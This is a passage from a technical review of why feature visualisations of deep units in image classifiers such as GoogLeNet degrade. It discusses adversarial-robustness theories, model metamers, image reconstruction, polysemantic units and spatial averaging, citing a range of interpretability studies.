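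| Superposition | Features that overlap with the unit's own, which differ from unit to unit | More dimensions, or fewer features to store |

Each cause can operate without the others. Allen-Zhu and Li's features are at right angles to each other, so the mixtures they form arise without superposition. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, every input is legitimate evidence, but compression alone still makes the network vulnerable. The fine detail that Yin and colleagues isolated is in the photographs before any network learns from them. How much each cause contributes in a real classifier remains an open question.

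Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses, then trained a new network on them with ordinary gradient descent. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, it classified 48% of test images correctly, compared with 4% for a network trained on the original photographs. Only the training images differed, so the tendency of gradient descent to build mixtures cannot be the whole cause.

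However, adversarial training on the original photographs reached 82%, so changing the images recovered only part of the robustness. The rebuilt images may also have given the network fewer features to store, in which case reduced superposition could explain some of the improvement.

The theories also differ on what adversarial training does to a network. If fragile features are the cause, training should remove them, whereas under the mixture theory it should keep the network's main features and clean them. The results of the ResNet-34 experiment fit the mixture theory better, though the experiment's design made large changes unlikely.

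Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found the opposite in small networks that had to store 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, which also reduced superposition. This suggests how fragile features and superposition could be connected, since a network that drops fragile features has fewer left to store. But the set-up made this result likely, because the attacks could change an input by roughly 1 in norm, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2.

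Other findings fit all three theories. The relabelling experiment is the best-known evidence for fragile features, but the direction Mw* is also made up of real features that agree with the label, so a network could learn something true from changes along it. Gorton and Lewis similarly argue that attacks that exploit superposition activate combinations of useful features.

The transfer of attacks from one network to another does not favour one theory over the others either, because two networks may share fragile features, the same mixture or similar overlaps. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way.

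The mixture and superposition explanations are especially hard to tell apart, because both predict that adversarial changes involve many features. Allen-Zhu and Li found that it took more features to reconstruct these changes for an ordinary network than for a robust one, which fits either explanation.

Units that respond to several unrelated things, such as those in GoogLeNet's deeper modules, do not establish whether the cause is superposition or dense mixtures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes research in which random starting weights and later training led one unit to respond to several features, even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own. A more direct test would be to compare the noise in visualisations of many units from the same layer. A large shared component would suggest dense mixtures, while noise that differs from unit to unit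 would suggest superposition.

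## Does pushing a unit to its maximum cause the problem?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. Perhaps this stronger activation alone makes recognisable objects disappear, because the search goes beyond anything the unit receives in ordinary use. If so, a visualisation that activates a unit only as strongly as a photograph does should look much more like a photograph.

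### The most probable image can be very unusual

Zhou and colleagues argue that a single best image is a poor example of what activates a unit, even when an image prior restrains the search. Suppose the prior is a penalty R(x) with weight λ, so that the search maximises s(x) − λR(x), where s(x) is the activation. The image it finds is also the peak of the probability distribution

π(x) ∝ exp(s(x) − λR(x)),

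where ∝ means "proportional to". This distribution favours images that activate the unit strongly and incur a small penalty. Feature visualisation shows its peak, but in high dimensions almost none of a distribution's probability need lie near the peak.

The most probable image under a distribution can be far from a typical one. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 (mid-grey) and variance 1. Each value is most likely to be near 0, so the most probable image is a blank grey square with every value at 0. But an image's squared distance from this centre is the sum of 150,528 squares that average 1 each. A typical image therefore lies about √150,528 ≈ 388 from the centre, and almost all lie between 385 and 391. An image would be near the centre only if nearly all its values were small at once.

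Zhou and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, with α between 0 and 1,

P(‖X‖ ≤ α√d) ≤ exp(−(1 − α²)² d/4).

For α = ½ and d = 150,528, the bound is exp(−21,168), or about 1 in 10⁹¹⁹³, so the chance of drawing an image even halfway towards the centre is effectively zero. An imprecise search does not solve the problem, because it still ends near the peak. Its errors would have to be about as large as the distance of 388 for it to reach typical images.

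However, the peak in this example is blank, and the typical images are the ones that look like static. The argument shows that a maximum can be unrepresentative, but not why it should contain speckle or fragments of objects. On its own, it also doesn't explain why the images get worse from module 4c of GoogLeNet to the deeper 5b, since an image has the same number of pixels whichever module the target is in.

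### Preferring high activations without maximising them

Zhou and colleagues propose to describe a unit by a whole distribution of images. Let p be the distribution of natural images. They look for the distribution q that stays as close to p as possible while its average activation reaches a chosen level. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is the tilted distribution

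q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)).

β sets how much activation counts relative to naturalness. At β = 0, the unit has no influence and q is the distribution of natural images. At β = 1, if two images are equally common in p and have activations of 3 and 5, the second is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable in q. As β grows, q concentrates on the images that activate the unit most strongly, and their naturalness matters less.

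In the Gaussian example, if the unit is linear, with s(x) = w · x and ‖w‖ = 1, tilting moves the whole distribution by βw. With β = 5, the average activation rises from 0 to 5, but the typical distance from the centre rises only from 387.98 to 388.01. An image drawn from q is a draw from the original distribution plus a faint trace of w. The peak of q is 5w, which shows only the unit's pattern. For a unit this simple, the peak is easier to read than a typical sample but far less representative.

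Tilting also differs from collecting the photographs that activate a unit above some threshold. Suppose activations on photographs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Keeping only photographs with activations above 3 gives an average activation of 3.28 and a divergence from p of 6.6. Tilting reaches the same average with a divergence of 5.4, because it does not exclude everything below a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average activation, tilting stays at least as close to natural images as thresholding does.

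They use a diffusion model in place of p to draw images from the tilted distribution. They also compared their method with MACO, which fixes frequency magnitudes, and adjusted each method so that its images activated a feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most. MACO's images still had high-frequency artefacts, so activations beyond the natural range probably did not cause them.

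### Do visualisations activate the same units as photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether visualisations produce the same activations inside a network as photographs do. They used the class outputs of GoogLeNet, where it is clear what each output should respond to. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and compared them with photographs that the network had classified correctly.

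At each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high if the same units are relatively active for both. They then rescaled the correlation so that 0 is the average for pairs of photographs from different classes and 1 is the average for pairs from the same class.

In the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0. In many of these layers, a visualisation of "crocodile" produced activations no more similar to those from photographs of crocodiles than to those from photographs of flowers or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third.

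An image can evidently raise a class output without producing the early activations that photographs of the class produce, so visualisations may not explain how the network handles photographs. But Geirhos and colleagues did not repeat the test with images that raised the output only to a natural level, so we cannot tell whether the extreme activation caused the difference. Class outputs are also among the targets whose visualisations most often show recognisable objects, so an image may be easy to recognise and still produce unnatural activations in the early layers.

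In another experiment, Geirhos and colleagues started from the 20 photographs that most strongly activated each of 84 GoogLeNet units and followed the gradient for 512 steps to increase the unit's activation. The less the gradient changed direction at the start, the easier people had found the unit to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and interpretability). Averaged over all the steps, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant (−0.13). A unit's behaviour close to photographs may therefore matter more than its behaviour far from them. Geirhos and colleagues call this "very preliminary evidence", and a second measure of how straight the path was showed no relationship with interpretability.

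### Units that no photograph activates

Some units have an activation of zero for every image in the ImageNet training set. Geirhos and colleagues call these silent units and counted them in four networks:

| Network | Silent units (one channel at one position) | Channels silent at every position |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.36% | 0.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.28% | 0.69% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.18% | 0.60% |
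| GoogLeNet | 11 units in all | None |

Many units are silent because a normalisation step gives them a large negative constant, a tiny weight or both, and the rectifier then sets the result to zero.

Geirhos and colleagues visualised five ordinary channels from one layer of ResNet-50 and five silent ones, which contribute nothing to the classification of any training photograph. They saw no obvious difference between the two groups, so a visualisation is not evidence that the network uses the pattern it shows.

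No training photograph activates a silent channel above zero, so any positive activation is outside its natural range. If leaving that range were enough to ruin an image, silent channels should have the worst visualisations. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because it comes from ten channels in one layer, and the ordinary channels' visualisations probably exceeded their natural range too.

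Geirhos and colleagues suggest that silent units may contribute to the unusual activations that visualisations produce. But GoogLeNet, the network in which they measured those activations, has only 11 silent units, so these can hardly contribute there.

### What a maximum cannot reveal

Even a perfect search reveals little about how a unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for a function f that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a person sees the images with the lowest and highest activations, x_min and x_max, and knows both activations, f_min and f_max. The person then predicts f(x) for new images using any rule.

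A guess halfway between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no guessing rule can guarantee a smaller error in general. For any f, there is another function with the same two images and the same two activations on which the rule's largest error is at least half the range.

One dimension is enough for the proof. Suppose the lowest activation is 0, at x = 0.2, and the highest is 1, at x = 0.8. One function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1 at x = 0.8. Another starts rising at x = 0.2, reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Their visualisations are identical, but at x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction from the visualisations is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

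How much a person can predict depends on what they already know about the function:

| What the person knows | What the visualisation guarantees |
|---|---|
| Nothing; or that f is a neural network, a trained network, made of linear pieces, or always increasing | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| That f is convex (bowl-shaped) | The largest error may still be a quarter of the range |
| How steep f can be | If the limit is low enough, whether f(x) is nearer the minimum or the maximum |
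| That f is linear apart from a constant, with several inputs | Nothing better than the halfway guess in the worst case |
| That f is constant, or linear apart from a constant with one input | Exact prediction |

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it to make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Participants in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues could still do much better than chance, because trained units are not arbitrary functions and the test was easy. The theorem is a reason for caution about any maximum, including a photograph that happens to be one. But it applies equally to sharp and noisy visualisations, and to every layer, so it does not explain why the images deteriorate.

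### Images that match a photograph's activations

Model metamers allow a more direct test, because they keep every unit in a layer close to a value that a real photograph produces. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, by Jenelle Feather and others, describes how to make them:

1. Record all the activations A that a photograph produces in the chosen layer.
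2. Start from a grey image with faint random noise.
3. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent for 24,000 steps to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A′ stands for the new image's activations.
4. Keep the result only if its activations match the photograph's better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network puts both images in the same category.

The search used no image prior. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* used metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time, and people in an earlier laboratory test had classified about 89% of ordinary photographs correctly.

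Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. In all ten standard networks tested, people found metamers from deeper layers harder to recognise, and their recognition was close to chance for the last layers, although the networks still classified the metamers correctly. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise. Imperfect matching does not explain this, because the metamers' activations usually had a correlation close to 1 with the photographs' activations, and closer matches were not easier to recognise.

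So images generated from deep layers can be unrecognisable even without extreme activation. Stopping gradient ascent early would therefore not be a reliable cure. Stopping when one unit reaches the activation it has for a photograph constrains only that unit, but a metamer closely matches the photograph's activations across the whole layer and can still look like noise.

Activity in early layers can also be unnatural when the target activation isn't extreme. A metamer that matches a photograph at a late layer generally produces different activations from the photograph in earlier layers. The differences that Geirhos and colleagues found in GoogLeNet could therefore arise even if the class outputs stayed within their natural range.

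Metamers also became less recognisable with depth in networks trained without category labels, and in networks trained on restyled photographs to rely less on texture. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, while training with random changes did not. Even in adversarially trained networks, metamers from late layers were harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 such networks, those that best resisted attacks did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099), so the benefit may come from another effect of adversarial training.

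Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise metamers made from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across many networks and layers, people and other networks had trouble with much the same metamers. This suggests that late metamers depend on peculiarities of the network that produced them. If the problem were only that people and networks recognise objects differently, other networks should have recognised the metamers more easily.

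### Does an image prior restore the photograph?

Unlike standard feature visualisations, metamers are made without an image prior, so their noise might come from the unrestrained search and not from the deep layer. To test this, the researchers made metamers from a standard AlexNet with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder than those from an adversarially trained network, and much harder than photographs.

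They took the penalty from Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, who had used it to reconstruct photographs from each layer of a version of AlexNet. Their method minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x),

where Φ(x) stands for the layer's activations and x₀ is the photograph. R_α penalises extreme pixel values, and R_V penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. (They also rescale x to the average norm of natural images.)

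With suitable penalties, reconstructions from all the convolutional layers were faithful to the original photograph but became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers that follow, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, showed arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. Reconstructing a photograph of a flamingo from the two deepest layers produced several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and sizes.

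Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried much weaker smoothing. The resulting images barely resembled natural ones, but their activations still matched the photograph's very accurately. With the smoothing they preferred, the error in the last layer was 8.5% of the average difference between the activations of two photographs. It fell to 5.3% when the smoothing had a hundredth of that weight, so the less natural image matched the photograph's activations in that layer more closely.

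Noise and jumbled fragments can therefore both appear at ordinary levels of activation. With little smoothing, the result doesn't look like a natural image. More smoothing makes it look more natural, but images from the deepest layers contain rearranged fragments, much like the collages from GoogLeNet's module 5b. These descriptions are Mahendran and Vedaldi's impressions, and AlexNet's fully connected layers have no exact counterpart in GoogLeNet. Even so, the results suggest that a smoothness prior can reduce the noise without recovering the object's layout.

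Other ways of reconstructing photographs give similar results about where information is lost. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports reconstructions from VGG19 that used a "deep image prior". This method generates the image with an untrained convolutional network, because such networks favour natural-looking structure. Reconstructions from the early and middle layers remained faithful even after the researchers substantially altered the activations.

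The deepest layers do keep some information about an image's layout. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn activations back into images. It recovered the colours and rough contours of a photograph from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. This network learns what photographs usually look like, so it can fill in plausible details that the activations lack, but it could not recover a particular photograph's contours unless the activations contained some information about them.

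### Why so many images fit the same activations

An image can change in many ways with almost no effect on a deep layer's activations. Module 5b of GoogLeNet has 7 × 7 × 1,024 = 50,176 activations, while the input has 150,528 values. Near any image at which the network behaves smoothly, the pixels can therefore change slightly in at least 100,352 independent directions without changing any activation in 5b, to a first approximation. After the network averages each channel over its positions, only 1,024 numbers remain, and the number of such directions rises to at least 149,504.

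If the layer were linear, gradient descent would never change the image in directions that don't affect the layer's activations. The starting noise in those directions would remain, and the photograph's content in them would never appear. In 5b, at least two thirds of the energy of random starting noise would remain. The metamers started with noise of about 13 brightness levels out of 255, so about 10 would be left, which would look like grain but be too faint to hide an object. Losing the photograph's content would matter more. A real network is not linear, and its gradient can also add new patterns that happen to produce the right activations.

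In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, Badger (2022) started from noise and adjusted it to match the activations that a photograph produced in an untrained ResNet50. In the deepest block, the activations got closer to the photograph's, but the distance between the generated image and the photograph grew. Badger found signs of the same behaviour after training.

Recovering the image depends on more than the number of activations. One of the later blocks has more than 369,000 outputs, compared with 268,203 values in the images Badger used, but reconstructing the photograph from that block still failed when the network was untrained. The network also loses information through downsampling and through rectifiers, which turn all negative values into zero. If rectifiers set half the units in each layer to zero, every layer would have to be twice as wide as the one before to preserve the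 whole image.

Badger tested the effect of width in small linear networks with 2,523 inputs. When a hidden layer had only 1,000 or 2,000 units, longer searches matched the output more closely but brought the image no nearer to the original. The image did approach the original when the layer had at least as many units as there were inputs. Adding more layers of sufficient width only slowed the search. Both effects probably contribute in a deep classifier, where some information is lost and some remains but is very hard for gradient descent to recover.

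Training affects what appears in place of the detail that deep layers lose. Badger obtained a nearly perfect copy of a photograph of a Dalmatian from the early layers of a trained ResNet50. The last two blocks still gave the general outline of a dog, but with a different pattern of spots. In the untrained network, the spots vanished at the same depth.

Badger then trained a ResNet50 to classify images of random noise and used it to reconstruct a photograph of a Tesla coil. The reconstructions from its middle and deep layers looked like the noise it had been trained on. He concludes that deep layers replace details of the input with patterns typical of the training data. His evidence is a handful of images judged by eye, but it suggests that reconstructions from a deep layer depend on what the network learned as well as on how much information the layer retains.

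## Do units in the deepest layers stand for objects at all?

A deep unit may not detect anything recognisable, although most of the explanations so far assume that it does and that the search fails to produce an image of it. If a unit in module 5b responds to several things, or to parts of things in no fixed arrangement, then a collage is an accurate picture of what it detects, and a better optimiser would only make the collage sharper.

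### One subject with many appearances

A photograph of a grocery store may show rows of fruit, a cashier or a shop front seen from the car park, and the unit for that class has to respond to all of them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call these appearances facets. They suspected that class visualisations go wrong partly because the search is not restricted to one facet, so different areas of the image develop towards different facets.

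Their method picks a facet through the starting image. For each class of CaffeNet that they visualised, they took these steps:

1. Record the activations of the last hidden layer (4,096 numbers) for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the class.
2. Compress these records to two dimensions, so that photographs with similar activations lie close together, and divide them into ten clusters.
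3. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
4. Run activation maximisation from each average image instead of from noise, with smoothing and random shifts as the image prior.

The bell pepper unit produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers. The cinema unit produced rows of seats in one image and an outside wall at night in another, and the bow tie unit produced cats wearing bow ties. Nguyen and colleagues judged the colours more natural and the layouts more coherent than in earlier work, but acknowledged that this is subjective.

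They also visualised hidden units and found no noticeable facets in the first two layers. From the third layer onwards, a unit's facets differed more and more, from small changes of pose to the difference between a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches seen from afar. This fits the general loss of clarity with depth, but it doesn't explain why class outputs, which also have many facets, often give clearer images than the hidden layer just below them.

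One of their own experiments also casts doubt on whether the search blends facets. They mixed two photographs from different clusters of the same class in varying proportions and started the search from each mixture. The result usually showed one facet or the other, and rarely a hybrid. Searches that started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole pepper. The average images may therefore help mainly by supplying a sky, a lawn or a rough layout, and less by keeping facets apart.

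Whether a blend is the best image depends on how the unit combines its evidence. Suppose two facets correspond to directions at right angles and the image has a norm of 1. If the unit adds up the evidence for each facet, a pure image scores 1 and an equal mixture scores 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, so the search should blend them. If the unit counts only the amount by which the evidence for each facet exceeds 0.8, the pure image scores 0.2 and the mixture scores 0. Deep units involve many thresholds, so either outcome is possible. Even with thresholds, the search can still produce an image with one facet on the left and the other on the right.

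*Feature Visualization* takes a different approach, in which the search makes several images of a unit at once and has to keep them different. For each image it computes a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active together,

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p),

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. A diversity term then penalises the cosine similarity between the tables of every pair of images. Because the sum runs over all positions, merely moving a pattern elsewhere in the image hardly changes its table, so the search has to change what it draws.

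Optimising for varied images produced several kinds of ball for a channel in module 5a. For a channel in 4a, the ordinary visualisation contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one curved upwards, so the channel probably detects fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. However, optimising for variety can also add unrelated things to the images, including eyes.

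A unit can have many facets and still be easy to interpret. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a unit in CLIP that responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. The researchers call such units extreme examples of multifaceted neurons, yet they found most of the units in this version of CLIP, an enlarged ResNet-50, readily interpretable. But they used photographs alongside the optimised images, so the optimised images alone may not have been enough to interpret the units.

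### Units with several subjects

A unit with several facets responds to different views of one subject, whereas a polysemantic unit responds to several subjects that appear to have nothing in common. An image of red peppers is an incomplete but useful picture of a bell pepper unit. A clear image of a cat, however, would mislead anyone studying a unit that responds equally to cats and cars.

The standard example is unit 55 in GoogLeNet's module 4e. With the diversity term, its visualisations show cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and *Feature Visualization* concludes that single units are not necessarily the right things to study.

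Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in CaffeNet's two hidden fully connected layers, where units often seemed to combine very different objects. One unit's image looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks, so the unit may detect "something underwater". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their clusters may have been impure, or that these units do combine different objects because they contribute to many classes. Two other methods for tracing a unit's input did not settle the matter. The facets of each class output, however, belonged to a single concept.

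This pattern resembles GoogLeNet's, where the units just below the clear class outputs are muddled. It makes sense if training requires only the outputs to correspond to nameable things. The layer below only has to provide numbers that a weighted sum can turn into class scores, so its units need not each stand for a nameable thing.

One can test whether individual units have a special status by visualising random directions in activation space (random weighted combinations of a layer's units) instead. According to *Feature Visualization*, Szegedy and others found random directions just as meaningful as single units, while later work by Bau, Zhou and others found single units interpretable more often. In Olah and colleagues' experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units did. For AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness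 and Interpretability* reports that the principal components of a layer's activations, the directions in which they vary most, gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than units did.

### Is the cat-and-car unit really a mixture?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of unit 55 that he had helped make famous. He now thinks the unit detects a V shape, which occurs in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

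Several other responses fit this description. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it responds to V-shaped flames. Round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

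The textbook chapter *Features* recounts that researchers had earlier considered "sleekness" as the shared property and rejected it because snakes and ferrets did not activate the unit. Snakes and ferrets are not V-shaped, so that test does not count against the new proposal. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* reports that the unit also responds to cats' legs, which are harder for the proposal to explain. Legs can form a V, but most do not form one as clearly as a fox's face does.

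Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This claim is weaker than saying the unit detects only V shapes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Measuring the unit's response to plain drawn Vs, and to cats' faces with the V removed, would show how much of the response is due to the shape.

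If Cammarata is right, the visualisations of unit 55 were accurate and people misread them. A V shape in an image has to belong to something, and the search may fill in whichever objects raise the activation a little further. Viewers then name the objects and miss the shape. The essay, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, mentions more than a hundred units in the same network that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. A visualisation of a pose unit could easily look like a collage of a car and a dog, even though the unit detects only the pose.

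Cammarata's other result is more relevant to module 5b. He found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After architectural changes like those later designers introduced to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were easily interpretable, even though the network's size and training data stayed the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Units in the smaller versions covered more general categories, such as cars instead of particular kinds of car.

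This is strong evidence that depth alone does not make units muddled. It also counts against a simple shortage of units as the explanation, since the improved network has no more capacity than the original. Retraining the original architecture still produced messy deep layers, which suggests that the cause lies in how that network learns.

The comparison has the same limitation as those with robust networks, because the new network has different units. An interpretable unit may also still have a poor optimised image, as do the units in 5a with quite specific subjects. But if Cammarata's result holds up, the collages in 5b are better evidence about a 2014 architecture than about deep layers in general.

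### Why a channel's image repeats itself

Even a unit with one clear subject can produce fragments if the target rewards repetition. Maximising a channel over all positions means maximising

f(x) = Σₚ a(p),

where a(p) is the channel's activation at position p. Suppose that the channel's response is proportional to the contrast of its preferred pattern. One copy that uses all of a fixed energy budget E scores √E. Dividing the same energy among n copies that do not overlap gives each a contrast of √(E/n), so their total is

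n × √(E/n) = √(nE).

Nine faint copies of a pattern therefore score three times as much as one strong copy. If the only limit is the range of each pixel, all nine copies can have full contrast and score nine times as much. An image also has room for more copies of a small pattern than of a large one, so the search may produce many dogs' heads instead of one complete dog.

The same thing happens with class outputs. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a single gradient step towards "ostrich" both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new ones. The resulting images often contained several ostrich heads without bodies. They got far fewer duplicates by first smoothing heavily, which tends to leave one blurry object in the middle, and then letting the central pixels change more than those near the edge.

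Optimising a unit's activation at a single position removes the direct reward for repeating a pattern across the image. This reduces repetition less for a unit in layer 5b, because one position there receives input from the whole image and may respond to fragments in several places.

### Does the network need to know where things are?

GoogLeNet averages each channel of 5b over its 7 × 7 positions before computing the logits. Shuffling the activations among the 49 positions would leave every average, and therefore every logit, unchanged. The final classification step therefore does not require 5b to preserve spatial arrangement, such as a head above a body.

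This does not prove that layout information is gone. Each position has a receptive field wider than the image, so a single activation could in principle represent "a head above a body". Whether a network learns such units depends on whether they help with classification.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019), Brendel and Bethge tested how well a classifier can do without units that stand for objects. They modified a ResNet-50 so that each unit in its last layer received information from only a small patch of the photograph. The network computed class scores for each patch separately and averaged them, so the arrangement of the patches had no effect. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of photographs. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, it did about as well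 as AlexNet.

A network can do well on ImageNet by collecting local evidence, and ordinary training may not reward it much for learning how whole objects fit together. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that preserved local detail but not layout. VGG-16's top-five accuracy fell only from about 90% on the original photographs to about 79% on the scrambled ones. A network that relies on local evidence can classify an image with the right fragments in the wrong places nearly as well as a photograph.

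Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found signs that networks partly compensate for the averaging step. Their article *Weight Banding* describes horizontal stripes in the weights that connect units in the last convolutional layers of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 to the layer below. Such a unit reads different channels from above and below its position. The stripes are absent in AlexNet, which has no averaging step, and training on photographs rotated by 90° produced vertical stripes instead. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position that averaging would otherwise discard.

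If so, a unit in 5b may respond to something like "sky-like texture over grass-like texture". Such a unit would carry some information about layout, but too coarse to keep an animal's eyes above its mouth. This might also help explain why images from this layer are so hard to name, although Petrov and colleagues did not test that.

Averaging over positions cannot be the whole cause of jumbled images, because CaffeNet and AlexNet produce them without it. Their first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position, so it can distinguish a head at the top from a head at the bottom. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless describe repeated heads without bodies in images from such networks, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from AlexNet's deepest layers contained several flamingos. ImageNet's labels may explain this better than the architecture does. An ostrich gets the same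 label wherever it appears in the image, so any network trained on these labels learns to disregard position.

Nguyen and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that classifiers learn the global structure and context of objects, because the images they generated by starting from cluster averages show, for example, ostriches on a grassy plain. The search did more than sharpen the starting image, since it often ignored the outlines in the average and produced the object at a different size. But the average had already supplied the colours and their arrangement, so these images are weak evidence that the network would have supplied them itself.

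### Which units to visualise in a vision transformer

Feature visualisation can maximise several kinds of number in a vision transformer. In each block, the attention part computes a query, a key and a value for every patch, and compares queries with keys to set how much each patch draws on the others. A feed-forward part then processes each patch separately. In ViT-B/16, it expands each patch's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each number and reduces them to 768 again.

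Ghiasi and colleagues compared these targets and found that individual queries, keys and values gave images that were hard to interpret, while the 3,072 feed-forward units gave much clearer ones. A short argument suggests why. The attention part uses a query q and a key k only through their product q · k. If R is any rotation, then

(Rq) · (Rk) = q · k,

so a network with all its queries and keys rotated would produce exactly the same outputs. An individual coordinate of a query has no special role, and there is little reason to expect it to correspond to a nameable feature. The same freedom does not exist for feed-forward units, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result.

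Some failures with transformers may therefore come from a poor choice of optimisation target. This explanation applies only to hidden units, because the meaning of a class logit is known. Fel and colleagues still found excess high frequencies when they maximised a transformer's class logits.

Ghiasi and colleagues also looked at where in the image each unit was active. In most layers, the active patches corresponded to the relevant object, much as in a convolutional network. In the last layer they no longer did, and Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that this layer acts as a learned form of averaging over the image. Transformers may therefore lose spatial layout at about the same stage as GoogLeNet, although they have no built-in averaging step.

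### Varied data and interpretable features

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe an extreme case of failed visualisation in a network trained to play CoinRun, a simple platform game with automatically generated levels. They tried many variations of the optimisation method, and none noticeably improved the images. Yet when they looked at game frames that strongly activated the same network, they could identify units for coins, enemies and other objects.

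Their explanation is that the game does not require much vision. A small pattern of pixels may be enough to identify a coin in the game's frames. A unit that relies on this pattern works reliably during play but behaves unpredictably on the many other images that gradient ascent can reach. The optimised image then shows the pattern, or something else that activates the unit, instead of a coin.

Hilton and colleagues generalise this into a diversity hypothesis that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. To test it, they trained agents on different numbers of game levels, from 100 to 100,000. Agents trained on more game levels had more interpretable features and also played unfamiliar ones better. They measured interpretability using frames from the game, so the experiment supports the hypothesis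 more directly than it supports the explanation for why the optimised images failed.

Applied to photographs, the hypothesis could explain the rise and fall through GoogLeNet. ImageNet contains many textures and object parts, but it has only 1,000 classes, and most of its photographs show one object in a typical setting. Its images may be diverse enough to produce clear detectors of fur and wheels, but not of anything more abstract. CLIP's interpretable deep units fit the hypothesis, since OpenAI trained CLIP on hundreds of millions of captioned images, but CLIP was also trained to do a different task.

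In Cammarata's experiment, the improved InceptionV1 learned interpretable units in its last layer from the same training data as the original. A lack of variety in ImageNet therefore can't explain why 5b is so muddled, although it may still limit what any network can learn from the dataset.

### Do sparse autoencoder features give clearer images?

If the trouble is that single units are the wrong targets, better targets should produce better images. A sparse autoencoder offers an obvious candidate. Each of its features reads a weighted combination of the layer's units,

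zₖ = Σⱼ Eₖⱼ aⱼ + bₖ,

usually followed by a threshold. Whenever the feature is active, its input gradient is Σⱼ Eₖⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x. This has the same form as the gradient of a class logit, so the same argument applies as for the ten channels that share an interest in pineapples. Their common subject adds up, while their other subjects do not.

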